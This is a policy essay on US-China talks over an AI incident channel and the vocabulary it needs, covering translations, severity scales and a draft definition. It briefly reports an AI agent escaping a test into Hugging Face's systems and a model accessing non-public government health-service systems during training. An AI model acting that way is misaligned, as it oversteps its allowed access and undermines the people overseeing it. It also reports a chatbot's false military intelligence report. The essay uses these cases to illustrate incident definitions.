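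In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published definitions of accident-related terms, ordered by severity. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one that has led to harm, for example to people's health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. A serious incident involves death, grave injury, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, among other things. A disaster is more severe still and may overwhelm a community's ability to cope.

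The OECD's ladder is the best material available, but China is not an OECD member and had no part in making it. Its definition of an incident also includes violations of human rights and intellectual property rights. Beijing would not want foreign governments raising its treatment of dissidents on an emergency line. Washington could use the intellectual property provision to complain about distillation (training one model on another's answers), which American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing. A joint team would probably keep the ladder and drop both provisions.

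The International AI Safety Report also has a glossary, which limits "loss of control" to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This definition is stricter than both the American and the Chinese team's because it excludes an agent that its developers stop after a day. It might define the top level of a scale.

Scientists have also produced short texts in both languages. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on red lines for AI. These include that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. People from both countries signed this wording, so a lexicon team could start from it. The team would still have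 to agree on how much money counts as "serious", because the scientists gave no figure.

### One agreement with two names

Reuters reported on 4 September that officials were preparing the first talks devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of significant AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews 2026). Both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month.

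Their texts differ, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House said the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept using "AI", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention "super intelligence".

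Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean a system far better than humans at almost everything. Nobody has announced building one, so a lawyer who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could conclude that the channel does not yet cover any incidents.

Translation makes the problem worse. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he would discuss SI in Shenzhen, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) translated the term as 超级智能 (chāojí zhìnéng), in quotation marks. This is the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A reader in Beijing who hadn't followed Trump's campaign to rename AI "SI" would think Bessent wanted to discuss future machines, not today's chatbots.

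CFR called the May summit's phrase about strategic stability "a mutually useful ambiguity" because both sides agreed on the phrase but each could give it its own meaning. The reverse happened in September, when there were two names for what is presumably one thing. The officials involved surely know this, so the damage is small, but a lexicon team would still have to agree on a title before starting on the entries.

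The scope of the talks, like their name, is unsettled. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether it had accepted the narrower American approach, focused on safety and warnings, after years of asking for something broader. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

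The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more definite agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, later in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

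The first promise covers a drone picking out a single truck, whereas a general who approved the whole campaign a week earlier would satisfy the second. "Involved" is looser than either glossary's definition of "meaningful human control", so this agreement needs a definition at least as much as the incident channel does.

On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the November round of the dialogue as set for that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of the round since.

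### What would count as an incident

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan for a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the columnist Wang Zhiyuan rightly asks who decides that a threat is serious, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. He considers this the main open question, but cites no official for that opinion.

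Even "incident" has no settled Chinese translation. The two candidates are 事件 (shìjiàn), an event, and 事故 (shìgù), an accident, and the CISS translation of Xiao's essay uses both. It translates "incident reporting" as 事故报告 but "major AI safety incidents" as 重大人工智能安全事件. It also uses 事故 for "accident" and 事件 for "event". A Chinese official working from that text might report only accidents, or every notable event.

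The nuclear industry has had shared terms for the severity of events since 1990, when the International Nuclear Event Scale was introduced. The scale has seven levels. The lower three are incidents (事件) of growing seriousness, and the upper four are accidents (事故). An AI team could copy this distinction, which specialists in both countries already know.

"Serious" poses a similar problem. Xiao's translators chose 重大 (zhòngdà) for both "major" and "significant", but 重大 is also the second highest of four grades in Chinese emergency law. A Chinese official might therefore read it as a specific grade where an American would expect a general adjective. The other obvious choice, 严重 (yánzhòng), is not a grade in that law.

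Three cases from this year show what the words would have to sort out.

- According to CNN, as Wang retells it, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.
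- An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open Chinese model helped to contain it.
- OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during internal training. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

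The channel most needs to cover the cargo ship case, but under the OECD's terms it was a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody came to harm. It wasn't loss of control in the American sense either, because the chatbot only wrote a false report that people believed. The other two cases look more like the runaway machines people worry about, but neither came close to causing a fight between the United States and China.

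These are the words the channel would need first:

| Word | Likely Chinese | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| incident | 事件 or 事故 | whether a near miss counts |
| serious | 严重 or 重大 | how much harm, and who judges |
| AI, super intelligence | 人工智能, 超级智能 | which systems the channel covers |
| accidental, unauthorized | 意外, 未经授权 | how sure a government must be before it says so |
| loss of control | 失控 | whether it is enough that either oversight or intervention has failed |
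| cross-border | 跨境 | whether harm in a third country counts |
| prompt | 及时 | hours or days, and whether to wait for the cause |

An international convention from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, offers a way to handle several of these at once. Governments must give notice of a nuclear accident if radioactive material crosses a border, or may cross one, and could matter to another country's safety. The test is the effect on the other country, and it includes effects that have not happened yet. A joint entry for the AI channel could follow the same idea:

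> Serious AI incident (严重人工智能事件): an event in which the failure, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system has caused deaths or the loss of critical services in the other country, or could lead either country to use force against the other. The term includes events whose cause is still unknown. A government does not accept blame by giving notice.

The cargo ship qualifies under this wording, but the Australian case doesn't, and Hugging Face probably doesn't. An American note and a Chinese note could follow, each explaining what "serious" and "critical" mean in that country's law.

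The draft still leaves a lot to judgment. Officials could read "could lead" broadly or narrowly, and a threshold about force would miss an AI system that quietly steals from banks in both countries. No wording would make the Pentagon call Beijing to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. If the incident became public later, the wording would only let Beijing say that the Americans had broken an agreed rule.

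The entry would also have to distinguish this channel from the one for military crises. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The cargo ship case falls under both channels, so officers on either side need to know in advance which line to use.

### Define first, or share first?

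In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says he thinks the lack of criteria is itself dangerous because, without a shared understanding of which incidents deserve notice and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting instead with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and build from there without first negotiating what each must disclose. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends a regular exchange between technical experts that is not a negotiation, and leaves red lines for later.

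History supports Chan's point about speed. The five nuclear powers took four years from setting up a working group to publishing their glossary, and they left out the hardest words. A channel that waited for a similar lexicon might miss several generations of AI models. The United States and the Soviet Union also managed without a joint glossary in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

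Sharing incident alerts before agreeing on definitions is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has no event as widely understood as a nuclear detonation. Usage can settle a term's meaning only if both sides use it often, and serious AI incidents may be too rare for that. Also, if Washington sent three alerts in a year and Beijing sent none, the Americans couldn't tell whether nothing had happened in China, whether Chinese officials had a higher threshold for reporting, or whether they were hiding something.

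Both of the more detailed designs for a channel give it a narrow scope. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the two militaries' regular talks about encounters at sea, which began in 1998. Those talks have continued through many years of poor relations, but they are also a warning, because the two sides spent much of their time disagreeing about whether the problem was unsafe flying or the American reconnaissance flights themselves.

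Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that officials would use routinely. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile acts by a state would be handled elsewhere. This division is sensible in principle but hard to apply in the first hour of a cyberattack, when nobody knows whether a government, a criminal or a runaway AI agent is responsible. Finding out is a main reason to call, so the channel would have to accept incidents before anyone could classify them.

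At the October event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, raised the broader objection that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. The two countries see the risks differently, and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic subjects for negotiation.

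This is a good argument against copying the nuclear glossary's long lists of inspection terms, because nobody can yet inspect an AI model the way inspectors weigh plutonium. It is a much weaker argument against defining terms at all. Standards consist largely of definitions, so Lewis's alternative would also produce a lexicon, written by engineers. An incident channel is also more like an alarm than a treaty, because it gives warnings without limiting anyone's weapons.

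The proposals for selective sharing and for a parallel glossary are more similar than they sound. Officials could take ten incidents that are already public, and each side could mark which ones it would have reported, how quickly and why. This would be selective sharing, since it reveals no secrets, and also a parallel glossary that uses cases instead of definitions. Drafters could use the cases where the answers differ to decide which sentences to write. They would need perhaps a dozen entries, which would take a few meetings if the governments want it.

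The governments would also have to bring in people who can recognize an incident. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments make the decisions. She would start by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. If an official at a contact point has to ask a company whether its model's behavior was unexpected, the official will be relying on the company's definition of "unexpected".

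### Can a glossary keep up?

ISO standard 22989 and its Chinese counterpart both came out in 2022, just before ChatGPT. The ISO standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner. In 2026, people who talk about agents mostly mean language models that use software and the web to carry out long tasks, so a glossary that kept the 2022 definition would mislead more readers than it helped.

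Definitions based on numerical thresholds can go out of date quickly. A 2023 executive order from the Biden administration required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to identify the most powerful systems. Developers have since learned to get much more out of the same amount of computing, which makes the threshold less useful, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. A lexicon that defined "frontier model" by a figure like this would need frequent revision.

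Politicians can also change terminology suddenly. The American glossary had been a list of "artificial intelligence" terms for two years when the White House adopted another name for the subject.

The words in the table above are less affected by all this than the technical ones. "Incident", "serious", "unauthorized" and "prompt" come from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where they have been used for decades, and a definition based on deaths or power grid failures doesn't depend on how the software works. "Loss of control" is in between, because engineers keep learning new ways for it to happen. The drafters could define the stable terms in the agreed text and put the fast-changing ones, such as "agent" and "frontier model", in a dated annex that the technical group revises.

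Revising a glossary takes people and money, and the nuclear experts promised updates but added only a few terms. The AI channel has an advantage because officials who use a definition every month, even for drills, will notice when it stops making sense.
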